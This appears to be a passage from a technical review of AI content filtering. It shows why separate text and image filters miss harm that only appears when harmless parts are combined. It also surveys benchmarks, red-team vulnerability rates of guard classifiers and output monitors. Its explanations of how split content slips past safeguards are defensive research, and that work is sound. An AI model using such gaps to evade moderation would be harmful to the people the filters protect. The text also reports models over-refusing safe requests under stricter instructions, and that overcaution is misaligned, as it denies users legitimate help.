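
1. The system passes a message when both parts pass.
2. The text of an S-S-U message also occurs in harmless messages that should pass, and so does the image.
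3. The filters therefore have to pass both parts, and the harmful message passes too. The only way to stop it is to block the text or the image everywhere.

A perfect unimodal filter flags a part only when that part is unsafe. In a correctly labelled S-S-U message, both parts are safe and only the combination is harmful, so two perfect filters have 0% recall on these messages. Real filters may catch a few by mistake. If a pair of filters wrongly flags 9.75% of harmless messages, and its mistakes don't depend on how the parts combine, it will also catch about 9.75% of S-S-U messages, the same share as if it blocked 9.75% of all messages at random.

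*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same words can fit both a safe and an unsafe picture. Its benchmark includes 1,200 query-image pairs for chat assistants, which combine the same kind of everyday question with a safe situation in half the pairs and an unsafe one in the rest. For example, a question about how to practise running is harmless with a picture of a clean walkway but dangerous with a picture of a cliff edge.

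To create the pairs, the researchers gave GPT-4o an ordinary photograph and had it suggest an activity that would be safe there, such as swinging a bat on a baseball field. The model then named a place where the same activity would be unsafe, such as inside a store. The researchers found pictures of those places and checked the results by hand. When a question appears once with each kind of picture, a text filter receives identical input both times, so it flags safe and unsafe pairs at the same rate.

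This is good evidence for the text half of the second step but weaker evidence for the image half, because the benchmark doesn't systematically pair each unsafe-looking situation with a harmless question. Everyday examples are easy to find, though, such as someone sending the same view from a cliff to ask the name of the bay below.

The same problem can arise with several images. A photograph of a house with its number visible is harmless, and so is a screenshot of someone's holiday dates. If the house and the dates belong to the same person, posting the images together reveals which house will be empty and when. A filter that scores images one at a time would pass both.

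### Adding the two scores

Instead of comparing each score with its own threshold, a system could add the scores and compare the total with a single threshold. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, write this kind of rule as:

*f*(*t*, *v*) = *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) + *f*<sub>V</sub>(*v*)

Here *t* is the text, *v* is the image, and each function on the right depends on only one of them. The rule also covers weighted sums, because the weights can be built into the two functions.

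Adding the image and text scores works when both parts are slightly suspicious, but a risk can also come only from their combination. An example from He and colleagues uses two pictures of a lifting sling, a strap for hoisting heavy loads, only one of which shows a frayed section. The user asks either about lifting a load or about using the sling in a lesson with no load. Only the frayed section and the lifting request together show a risk, although the researchers still want a warning to check the whole sling when the lifting request comes with the other picture.

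Suppose the frayed picture and the lifting request each score 0.4, while the other picture and the lesson each score 0.1. Separate filters with a threshold of 0.5 would pass all four combinations. Adding the two scores gives 0.8 for the risky combination, 0.5 for each mixed combination and 0.2 for the other picture with the lesson. A threshold of 0.7 on the total catches the risky combination and passes the other three.

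Separate checks of text and image don't work when the harm depends on a mismatch between the two. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020) gives the example of "Look how many people love you", a caption that is kind over a picture of a crowd and cruel over an empty desert. The caption "Nobody here is worth talking to" is instead harmless over the desert and cruel over the crowd.

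Let *x* be the score of the first caption, *y* the score of the second, *c* the score of the crowd, *d* the score of the desert and *T* the threshold. The system has to satisfy four inequalities:

- "Look how many people love you" over the crowd should pass: *x* + *c* < *T*
- "Look how many people love you" over the desert should be a block: *x* + *d* ≥ *T*
- "Nobody here is worth talking to" over the desert should pass: *y* + *d* < *T*
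- "Nobody here is worth talking to" over the crowd should be a block: *y* + *c* ≥ *T*

Adding the two inequalities for the harmless pairs gives *x* + *y* + *c* + *d* < 2*T*. Adding the two for the cruel pairs gives *x* + *y* + *c* + *d* ≥ 2*T*. These can't both be true, so no choice of scores and threshold gets all four pairs right.

Multiplying the scores or taking the higher one doesn't help either, because the problem affects every rule in which raising one part's score can never turn a block into a pass. If the first caption scores at least as high as the second, any such rule that blocks the second caption over the crowd must also wrongly block the first caption there. If the second caption scores higher, any such rule that blocks the first caption over the desert must also wrongly block the second caption there.

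Hessel and Lee generated artificial pairs of vectors, one representing a text and the other an image, and labeled each pair by whether the vectors pointed in broadly similar or opposite directions. A linear model, which can only add the contributions of the two vectors, got 52.8% of the labels right, barely better than guessing, while a small neural network that could model interactions between them got 99.0%.

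The linear model received both vectors joined end to end. A guard therefore needs to cover both the image and the text, but that coverage is not sufficient. A guard that receives both but only adds up the evidence from each has the same weakness as two separate filters with a shared threshold.

### How much each part reveals

In information theory, one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the four caption-picture pairs are equally common, half are cruel, so learning whether a pair is cruel takes one bit.

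The caption "Look how many people love you" is cruel with only one of the two pictures, so reading it alone leaves the odds of harm even and provides 0 bits of information about harm. The same is true of the other caption and of each picture alone. A caption and picture together show whether the pair is harmful, so they provide 1 bit.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides the information in two inputs into redundancy (which either input provides), uniqueness (which only one provides) and synergy (which only the two together provide). The captions follow the exclusive or (XOR) pattern, in which all the information is synergy. The sling follows the AND pattern, in which a risk requires two conditions at once.

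| Four equally likely pairs | Text alone | Image alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (XOR) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Sling (AND) | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits |

In the sling example, a lesson with no load is never risky, and a sling without visible damage never counts as a combined risk. The request and the picture therefore each give a partial clue, which a filter that receives only one of them can use. The captions contain no such clues, and a larger text classifier or more labelled captions wouldn't change that as long as the four pairs stay equally common.

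### Stricter thresholds

A system could still catch the cruel pairs by blocking some parts wherever they appear. The table shows how the main options would affect the four pairs if the system blocks a message whenever either part is on its list.

| What the system blocks everywhere | Cruel pairs caught | Harmless pairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Any one caption or picture | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
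| "Look how many people love you" and the crowd | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| "Look how many people love you" and the desert | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Both captions or both pictures | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The third option looks fairly good because the example contains only four pairs. On a real service, people would also send crowd pictures from concerts, weddings and football matches. If a service receives 10,000 messages with pictures of crowds and the text makes 10 of them cruel, blocking crowds catches those 10 but also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, a precision of 0.1%.

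Even a model that receives both parts may refuse more safe pairs when it is told to be stricter. When Palaskar and colleagues switched Gemini 1.5 from an instruction that emphasised helpfulness to one that emphasised harmlessness, its refusal rate rose from 53.9% to 90.8% for unsafe pairs and from 4.6% to 34.7% for safe pairs. Qwen2.5VL-32B, an open VLM, also refused more unsafe pairs with the harmlessness instruction, but it refused fewer safe ones.

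Zhou and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they asked models to reason explicitly about safety. Average performance improved, but the models became oversensitive in safe situations.

### Putting the picture into words

Caption-based auditing can catch content that is harmful only in combination, because the text judge receives a caption of the image along with the text. Given the text "Look how many people love you" and the caption "an empty desert with nobody in sight", a capable judge has enough information to recognise the insult.

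But "Sand dunes under a blue sky" is an accurate caption of the same picture, and it doesn't mention that there are no people. The insult depends on that absence, and captions usually list what is present. The judge also has to read the caption and the prompt together, since each is harmless on its own.

Describing the parts doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them correctly. Palaskar and colleagues asked models, which still had access to the image, to describe it, summarise the text and assess the combination before giving a verdict. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 45.8 to 54.4 and a small Qwen model's from 42.3 to 51.4, but the scores of three stronger models changed by about one point or less. The best score was 65.3, compared with 91.0 for human annotators.

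JudiAct, a guard from He and colleagues, writes short notes about the facts, the conditions for helping and the relevant rules. It then checks the notes against the original picture and request before deciding, so it doesn't depend entirely on its own description. If the notes omit the frayed section of the sling, the guard can still find it in the picture.

### Weak clues in one part

In practice, many harmful messages are not pure S-S-U cases. The text or the image contains a weak clue, such as an odd phrase or a risky object, that a separate filter can learn to use. He et al. note that the wording of a request can reveal what is risky in an image, so a guard can give the right label without using the image.

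In the VLSU annotation data, 126 of about 28,000 comparisons between two annotators concerned S-S-U pairs, in which the image and text are each safe but are unsafe together. Another 459 concerned pairs that were unsafe together and had at least one borderline part but no unsafe part. In this dataset, then, unsafe pairs with a borderline part as a weak clue were more than three times as common as S-S-U pairs.

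Separate filters could catch those pairs by blocking every borderline part, but they would also block about 18 acceptable pairs for every unsafe one. In 8,455 comparisons, the pair had a borderline part, no unsafe part and a joint label of safe or borderline. The researchers chose the mix of material, so the proportions on a real service could be very different. The comparison still shows that a borderline part can be a sign of harm but too weak a sign to justify a block.

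Hessel and Lee found that combining separate clues from the text and the image is often enough for ordinary classification tasks. Their method, EMAP, removes the effect of interactions between text and image from a trained model's predictions. It runs the model on every pairing of text and image, then averages the results to estimate how much each text and each image contributes on its own. The adjusted prediction is the text's average plus the image's average, minus the overall average.

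EMAP reduced a model's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures that its creators had balanced to require both the picture and the question. It often made little or no difference on seven tasks without this balancing, including predicting the sentiment of tweets, the popularity of Reddit posts and the intent behind Instagram posts. None of the seven tested safety filtering, but the results show that a model can do well on image-text material while treating the image and text almost independently.

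The impossibility argument therefore applies only to the pure case. Separate filters can catch some compositional harm when the parts contain usable clues, and a filter on the model's output may catch harm they miss if the answer puts it into words. How much these filters catch in practice has to be measured.

### The Hateful Memes dataset

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI published the Hateful Memes dataset in 2020 to test whether a classifier could interpret text and images together. Researchers had found that models could do well on many supposedly multimodal tests while making little use of the image.

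The team started with more than a million images from public social media groups. Annotators removed duplicates, slurs, images that weren't memes and other unsuitable material. They then rebuilt the remaining memes with licensed stock photographs and rated the new versions for hatefulness. The final dataset contained 10,000 memes, which took an average of 27 minutes each to annotate.

For each hateful meme, annotators tried to make *benign confounders*, which are harmless versions that change as little of the image or text as possible. The researchers' example uses a meme that is mean but not hateful, with the caption "Love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the caption into a compliment. Changing only the caption, to a remark about how skunks smell, also makes the meme harmless.

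Confounders also help identify memes in which one part is harmful by itself. If annotators can't find a replacement image that makes a meme harmless, the text is probably hateful by itself, although they may have missed a suitable image.

Half of the test set was hateful. Memes that were hateful only through the combination of image and text made up 40% of the set, and memes with an image or text that was hateful on its own made up another 10%. The harmless half consisted of image confounders (20%), text confounders (20%) and randomly chosen memes (10%). A perfect image filter and a perfect text filter, used separately, would catch only the 10% with a hateful image or text and correctly pass the harmless half, for an accuracy of 60% and a recall of 20%. The table shows what the models of 2020 achieved.

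| Method | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Image only (better of two models) | 52.7% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Average of image and text scores | 63.2% |
| Best joint model | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

Much more capable models have since replaced all the ones in the table, but the order of the results is still informative. Averaging the two scores added only 0.4 percentage points to the text-only result, well within the variation between training runs. The best joint model added 6.7 points, although it still performed far worse than people. The text-only result was slightly above 60%, which suggests that some memes labelled as hateful only in combination had clues in their wording.

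Researchers still use confounders. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) shows a caption in which "blast" means a good time over a picture of friends dancing but invokes a racist stereotype about explosions over a picture of a man in traditional dress.

A hateful meme with one confounder of each kind gives three pairs, which isn't enough to rule out adding scores. A system could give the skunk and the compliment moderately high scores and set a threshold that only their sum exceeds. Testing for a conflict like the one between the four inequalities requires the fourth pair, in which both the image and the text are replaced.

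He and colleagues include all four pairs in their benchmark, JudiBench, which contains 123 sets of two images crossed with two requests. They summarise each set with a formula:

Δ = (*f*<sub>00</sub> − *f*<sub>01</sub>) − (*f*<sub>10</sub> − *f*<sub>11</sub>)

The first subscript identifies the image and the second the request, and *f* is 1 if the combination is risky and 0 otherwise. A nonzero Δ means that changing the request affects the risk differently for the two images. For the sling, Δ is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. For the crowd and the desert, it is (0 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −2. A sum of two scores with a suitable threshold can still classify all four pairs correctly when Δ is 1 or −1, but no such sum can when Δ is 2 or −2.

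Of the 123 sets, 60 have a Δ of zero, 60 have a nonzero Δ and 3 are unresolved. The balance matters because a guard shouldn't assume that changing the picture always changes the meaning of a request.

*MCBench* (2026) extends the approach to messages that combine an image, an audio clip and an utterance, and pairs safe scenarios with unsafe ones. If the harm depends on all three, a guard that receives only the image and the utterance can miss it, just as a text filter can miss harm that depends on a picture.

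## How often deployed filters miss such content

Some commercial services accept text and an image in one request, as OpenAI's moderation endpoint has done since September 2024. Unlike separate text and image filters, these services receive both inputs together, so they could in principle detect compositional harm. Researchers have tested whether they do.

### A text and an image

Cui and colleagues ran an early test in May 2025. Their dataset, MMIT, contains 2,100 image-text pairs in which the image and the text are each meant to be harmless alone. Half are statements, like a social media post with a picture, and half are prompts for a VLM. The pairs are divided equally among seven categories, including physical harm, illegal activities and misinformation.

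About 600 pairs came from existing collections. For the rest, GPT-4o wrote harmful scenarios and divided each between a text and a picture, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 then drew. GPT-4o checked the parts and the combination, and the researchers and their colleagues reviewed every pair twice. Finally, GPT-4o had to explain the harm in each pair, given its harm category, and an annotator revised any pair that GPT-4o described as safe. This probably made the test easier for GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested.

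The researchers compared these pairs with explicit material from other datasets, where the harm is easier to see. The table shows accuracy, and a dash marks a test they did not run.

| Material | Harmful / harmless items | OpenAI's endpoint | Llama Guard 3 Vision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional statements | 210 / 210 | 50% | – | 75% |
| Compositional prompts | 210 / 210 | 50% | 52% | 88% |
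| Explicit statements | 423 / 200 | 81% | – | 92% |
| Explicit prompts | 365 / 359 | 54% | 73% | 93% |

The endpoint scored about 50% on a balanced test, as random guessing would, but it did so by passing nearly everything. Its F1 on harmful items was below 1%.

The endpoint's drop from 81% to 50% on statements suggests that it had trouble with combinations, although calling every explicit statement harmful would have scored 68%. The prompts are weaker evidence, because the endpoint was close to chance even when the harm was explicit. It also had trouble with calm requests for something dangerous in the text-only tests by Choi and colleagues. The gap on prompts is clearer for Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard for conversations with VLMs, which fell from 73% to 52%.

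Some of the endpoint's errors occur because it lacks a relevant category, such as one for misinformation. But misinformation makes up only a seventh of MMIT, and the endpoint missed almost everything else too.

ShieldVLM, a guard that Cui and colleagues trained on other MMIT items, scored best, with 89% on compositional statements and 91% on compositional prompts. Those scores may be inflated, because the harmless items came from different sources and a trained guard could learn to tell the sources apart. When the researchers trained ShieldVLM to give a verdict without reasoning, its average accuracy fell by less than one point on compositional material but by more than five on explicit material. They suspect it had learned superficial patterns in the compositional items.

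MMIT is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the general-purpose ones it tested. But it showed that a service can accept both modalities and still miss nearly every harmful combination.

### Several images

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, July 2026) tested harm spread over several images with no text. In one example, the pictures show scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. None breaks a typical image policy by itself, but together they suggest an overdose.

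Their dataset, MIIT, has 1,434 harmful image sets in seven categories. Some came from two existing collections of multi-image puzzles, which the researchers relabelled. For most sets, language models wrote the scenarios and two image generators produced the pictures. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed labels, and a label counted only when all three models agreed. Two of four PhD-level annotators also reviewed each set, first one image at a time and then as a whole.

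The test contained 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets. "Caught" is recall, and subtracting "passed" from 100% gives the false positive rate.

| System | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 6% | 99% |
| Alibaba (merged image) | 10% | 95% |
| OpenAI's endpoint (merged image) | 16% | 97% |
| Baidu (merged image) | 22% | 97% |
| Tencent (merged image) | 30% | 83% |
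| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 81% |
| MiShield-8B | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 67% |

The general-purpose models did far better than the moderation services. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most harmful sets but wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms but missed about a quarter of the harmful sets. In one harmless set, it mistook collectible tickets, cash and handwritten records for an illegal deal.

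MiShield-8B, the researchers' own guard, had the best balance, but it had the advantage of training on datasets made in the same way as the test. Its accuracy was 91.1% on the main test and 86.7% on harm categories held out of its training. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% on both.

### What merging the images costs

The four commercial services are designed for single images, so Lv and colleagues merged each set into one picture. This gave the services a better chance of catching the content than ordinary use, in which they would score each harmless picture separately. But merging also makes a set harder to interpret, as the researchers found when they gave other systems the merged pictures.

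| System | Caught, separate images | Caught, merged | Passed, separate images | Passed, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 59% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 71% | 81% | 90% |
| MiShield-8B | 92% | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 64% | 67% | 91% |

Merging the pictures lowered GPT-5.4's recall by 17 percentage points and gave it more false alarms. The other three flagged fewer sets, both harmful and harmless. Even with merged pictures, GPT-5.4 caught almost twice as many harmful sets as the best commercial service, so merging explains only part of the services' poor results.

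Missing categories again explain some of the misses, since OpenAI's endpoint doesn't score images for hate, and hate and extremism make up 19% of MIIT. The endpoint flagged 16% of the harmful sets and only 3% of the harmless ones, so it could partly tell them apart from the merged pictures.

Llama Guard 4 caught only 6%, even though it received the images separately. It also did poorly on two image-safety benchmarks where a picture can be harmful by itself, with F1 scores of only 26% and 18% in *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

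In both MMIT and MIIT, guards received all the parts and still missed most of the harm. A service that accepts text and images, according to its product page, may therefore still miss harmful combinations of them. Customers who need to detect these combinations have to test for that separately, with pairs or sets whose parts are harmless alone.

### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

VLSU, the benchmark with the rooftop example, uses real photographs and more careful human labels. It measures how well general-purpose VLMs classify image-text pairs, so its results apply only indirectly to moderation services.

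To build the dataset, Palaskar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 suggest subjects for pictures in 15 harm categories. They retrieved a different photograph for each of the 8,187 pairs, and a model wrote a text to go with it. One of the researchers labelled the images. Experienced annotators, usually three per pair, labelled the text and the image-text combination. Their overall agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

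Five VLMs then labeled each pair safe, borderline or unsafe. They were correct about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. On S-S-U pairs, which are unsafe only in combination, their accuracy ranged from about 20% to 55%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The S-S-U figures are based on few examples. Three annotators produce three comparisons per pair, so the 126 comparisons between annotators for this pattern probably came from only about 40 pairs. A measured accuracy of 50% could therefore easily be 15 points too high or too low. That uncertainty matters when ranking the models, but it is much too small to explain the fall from 90%.

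The researchers also tested the models on each image and each text alone. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had judged both parts correctly, so a better image or text classifier would not have prevented those errors. The models' verdicts on combinations agreed more closely with their verdicts on the text than with those on the image, which suggests that they underused the image.

The harmlessness instruction made Gemini 1.5 refuse more unsafe pairs, but it also raised the refusal rate for borderline pairs from 10.4% to 62.4%. Borderline pairs deserve an answer, such as one that asks what the product in a photograph does to rats. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and borderline pairs shrank from 43.5 to 28.4 percentage points, so the instruction acted like a lower threshold for refusal and did not help the model tell the two apart.

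Newer models were evaluated on a simpler test in which borderline pairs counted as safe. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 shared the best F1 score, 74.6%, compared with 91.0% for human annotators. Based on its F1 and accuracy, GPT-5 caught about 82% of unsafe pairs and wrongly flagged about 19% of the others. These scores combine all patterns, so they don't show how the newer models handle S-S-U pairs. The MIIT results are a better guide to the models of 2026, although they concern sets of images and all three companies have since released stronger models.

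### Tests with no harmless items

GLM-4.1V, an open VLM with 9 billion parameters, labelled 99.5% of the pairs in MSTS unsafe. MSTS consists of S-S-U pairs, so the model appears to be excellent at detecting compositional harm.

Every pair in MSTS is unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. On VLSU, which also contains acceptable pairs, GLM-4.1V's accuracy was 40.8%, and its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 87% of the acceptable pairs. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same accuracy on VLSU, but GPT-5 caught 89.8% of the MSTS pairs and Haiku 4.5 caught 49.5%. Recall for compositional harm therefore means little without a false positive rate from similar material.

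Harmless test items also need to be difficult enough to reveal false alarms. A guard can correctly allow a photograph of a beach without understanding how parts combine, but it may wrongly flag a pair in which one part looks dangerous and the whole is harmless. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 428 such pairs from an earlier benchmark, including some about fictional scenes. GuardReasoner-Omni, a guard that accepts text, images, audio and video, wrongly flagged 67% of them. It wrongly flagged 24% of 550 easier requests, whose parts were all labelled safe.

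### Explicit harm in harmless surroundings

Adding harmless material can also make a guard miss explicit harm. Jiang and colleagues studied this with 11,024 harmful requests to AI systems that generate video with sound. Each request combines two or more of text, images, audio and video. In 1,450 requests, every part is harmless alone. In 7,224, at least one part is harmful and at least one is harmless, which the researchers call "diluted harm". In the remaining 2,350, every part is harmful.

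The researchers took scenarios from existing safety datasets and attack collections, and used AI models to add more. GPT-5 wrote harmless counterparts to the scenarios, and other models turned both versions into pictures, speech and clips. An AI model screened the results, then three reviewers checked them in two rounds.

To isolate the effect of dilution, the researchers took 100 requests, each with one harmful part, and added harmless parts one at a time while keeping the harmful part the same. They trained their own guard, PerceptGuard, to recognise diluted and compositional harm.

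| Guard | One harmless part | Two harmless parts | Three harmless parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 79% caught | 70% | 60% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 73% | 59% | 56% |
| PerceptGuard | 76% | 89% | 79% |

The longer requests still led to harmful videos. MiniMax-H3, one of the video generators, produced the intended harmful scene for 79% of requests with one harmless part and 83% of those with three.

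Separate filters have an advantage here, because a filter that receives only the harmful part produces the same result whatever accompanies it. Qwen3Guard, which takes only text as input, flagged 31, 30 and 30 of the 100 requests at the three stages. It flagged few because most of the harmful parts weren't text, but adding harmless parts barely changed the number. A system that replaces its separate filters with a joint classifier could therefore miss some explicit harm that it used to catch.

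Compositional harm was harder still for most of the guards. In 725 of the requests, a harmful event emerges only when the harmless parts are taken in order. Qwen3-Omni caught 49% of these, compared with 74% of openly harmful requests, and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 52%, compared with 86%. PerceptGuard caught 92%. Two 2026 guards for text and images, SingGuard and Nvidia's Nemotron guard, caught 36% and 13%. Their scores are low partly because they could not process audio or video, and requests they had to skip counted as misses.

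### Drawn pictures and labels from models

MMIT, MIIT and Multi2AV-Safety rely heavily on generated pictures. This lets researchers create examples of rare harms without collecting people's private posts, but it may make the tests unrepresentative. Most of the conventional filters that Qu and colleagues tested did worse on generated images than on photographs, so some misses in MMIT and MIIT may come from the style of the images. Generated sets can also lack the irregularities of real posts, such as an odd phrase or object that helps a filter, or a local reference that no model recognises. The results on VLSU's photographs suggest that the difficulty with combinations is real, but miss rates could be quite different on a live service.

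Using AI models to label a benchmark can also give those models an advantage when they are evaluated on it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all helped label MIIT and were then evaluated on it. On any set where their agreement decided the label, all three were scored against labels they had helped choose. Human review limits this advantage but doesn't necessarily remove it.

Jiang and colleagues had three AI models and three human experts assess 32,592 generated videos. The experts all agreed on 96% of the videos, and a majority of them judged 76% harmful. The AI models all agreed on only 62%, and a majority of them judged 49% harmful. The models missed harm that depended on picture and sound together, so the researchers used the experts' labels for their results. A dataset labelled only by such models would record some compositional harm as safe, and a guard that made the same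 mistakes would be scored as correct on those videos.

Combining several AI judges doesn't fully solve this. Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of three guards, which often disagreed, into five-level safety labels for requests and answers. When five people labelled 600 items from the wider dataset, which also includes images, their most common choice matched the original level exactly for 52.5% of items and was within one level for 83.8%. Many of the mismatches are therefore disputes about borderline content, which a test with only two labels has to classify as either safe or unsafe.

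People find some of these cases hard too. One MIIT set, labeled safe, combines a meat stall with anatomical models of organs. Another, labeled unsafe because it suggests human butchery, combines a butcher's counter with men in lab coats examining mannequins. MiShield got both wrong, but a reasonable person could dispute either label. In a separate check of 200 test items, annotators agreed with MiShield's verdict on 88%.

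### From a test set to real traffic

None of the four studies measured how common compositional harm is on a working service. Half of the MIIT test is harmful by design. OpenAI's recall of 16% may understate the share of harmful posts its endpoint catches in practice, because most of those posts may contain explicit material, which the endpoint catches more often.

The balance also makes flags look more reliable than they would be in use. On the MIIT test, about 74% of the sets that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged were harmful. Suppose instead that a service receives a million image sets and 100 of them are harmful only in combination. With the recall and false positive rates from the test, the systems would flag roughly these numbers:

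| System | Harmful sets flagged | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint (merged image) | 16 | 34,800 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 62,700 |
| MiShield-8B | 92 | 97,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 327,500 |

The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because holiday photographs are easier to recognise as harmless than some of the sets in the test. But even if Claude Opus 4.6 raised a hundredth as many false alarms, it would still flag about 35 harmless sets for every harmful one.

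A company could estimate how common such harm is by taking a random sample of the messages its filters passed and having people judge each message as a whole. The sample would have to be large. If one message in 10,000 were harmful only in combination, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 messages to find each one.

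## Filtering what the model produces

A VLM interprets the image and the text together, so if harmless parts combine into something harmful, its answer may state the harm in plain words. An ordinary text classifier applied to the output could then catch some of what separate input filters miss.

### When the answer reveals the harm

A user uploads a photograph of a house with its number visible and a screenshot of the owners' holiday dates, and asks, "When should I go round?" Each part passes its filter. The model replies, "They're away from 3 to 17 August, so you could break in then without being disturbed." A text classifier with a category for illicit acts can flag that sentence without either picture, because the model has already combined the inputs and its reply explicitly mentions breaking in.

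But the model could also reply, "Any time from 3 to 17 August." Although this answer is just as useful to a burglar, the classifier receives only a pair of dates.

The rooftop example is even harder to filter, because the model's only reply to the remark about falling is that it's good to try new things. That would be a fine reply to someone considering a new hobby, so there is nothing in the answer alone for a classifier to flag.

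In the burglary example, the model infers the user's intent and helps. In the rooftop example, it misses the risk, so the answer contains nothing about it. Checking only the answers is therefore a better safeguard when a model complies with a harmful request than when it misinterprets one. Misinterpretation is common with compositional harm, as the low scores on VLSU's S-S-U pairs showed.

An answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. If someone sends a picture of flames and smoke and asks where the elevator is, "At the end of the hall, on the left" may be accurate, but it lacks a warning against using an elevator in a fire. A filter can't detect that omission unless it receives the picture.

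### How much of the exchange to check

An output filter can receive the answer alone, the answer with the prompt, or the answer with the prompt and the image. The table shows whether each option gives the filter enough information to recognise the harm.

| The filter receives | "You could break in then" | "At the end of the hall" | "It's good to try new things" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | No | No |
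| Answer and prompt | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Answer, prompt and image | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding the prompt helps a little with the rooftop, because a cheerful reply to a remark about falling looks odd, but the user could still be talking about skydiving. It doesn't help with the fire, because a question about an elevator and an answer about a hall look like an ordinary exchange. With the third option, the filter can recognise the harm but may still miss it.

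In the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one classifier read the prompt and another read only the answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, later testing showed that an answer could look harmless alone but be recognisably harmful next to its prompt. The company replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which first assesses the prompt and then scores the answer in batches of tokens, with the prompt still available to it.

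*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. Testers tried to get the guarded model to answer eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real queries refused |
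|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved both the vulnerability rate and the refusal rate. Unlike a stricter threshold, more context can reduce both kinds of error. The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker than it looks in the table, because the testers found only 13 in the first system and 2 in the second. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in the second, and they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance.

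The exchange classifier initially used 50% more compute because a larger model had to read the answers. The researchers then added a less compute-intensive classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first classifier can be oversensitive. Newer models and more efficient software also helped reduce compute.

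In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a small set of trained weights that turns the protected model's internal vectors into a score. The model computes those vectors anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% more computation if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers it published in 2025.

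Anthropic also reports 87% fewer refusals than with the 2025 system, a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about a third, and the exchange classifier without a probe had an even lower refusal rate.

Some users, such as chemistry students, can also get far more false alarms than the average suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first generation of classifiers on chemistry questions from real conversations. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

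Cunningham and colleagues ran these tests on text. A VLM's internal vectors also depend on the image, so a probe could in principle cover the whole exchange without a second model to process the image. The probe may not recognise the rooftop, though, because it can only use what the protected model has inferred.

### Checking during or after the answer

A service that waits for the complete answer gives its filter the most context, but the user has to wait as well. If the service shows the answer as the model writes it, the filter has to classify fragments. "The quickest way to kill" could continue with "a frozen process" or with something harmful.

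A classifier trained on complete answers tends to stop harmful answers late because it is less accurate on partial text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced a dataset of 29,000 prompt-answer pairs with a label for every token, and used it to train a monitor that classifies the partial answer after each token.

*SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging every token makes verdicts unstable and runs the guard too often, and proposes checking each sentence instead. The model keeps writing while the system holds each sentence in a buffer for the guard to check. The user sees only sentences that have passed, after a short delay.

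*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to predict whether an unfinished answer will become harmful. During training, a model continues each unfinished answer many times, and the guard learns to predict how harmful the continuations will be on average. With 8 billion parameters, the guard had an F1 of 81.9 on streamed answers, compared with 80.4 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't need anyone to mark the exact word at which an answer becomes harmful.

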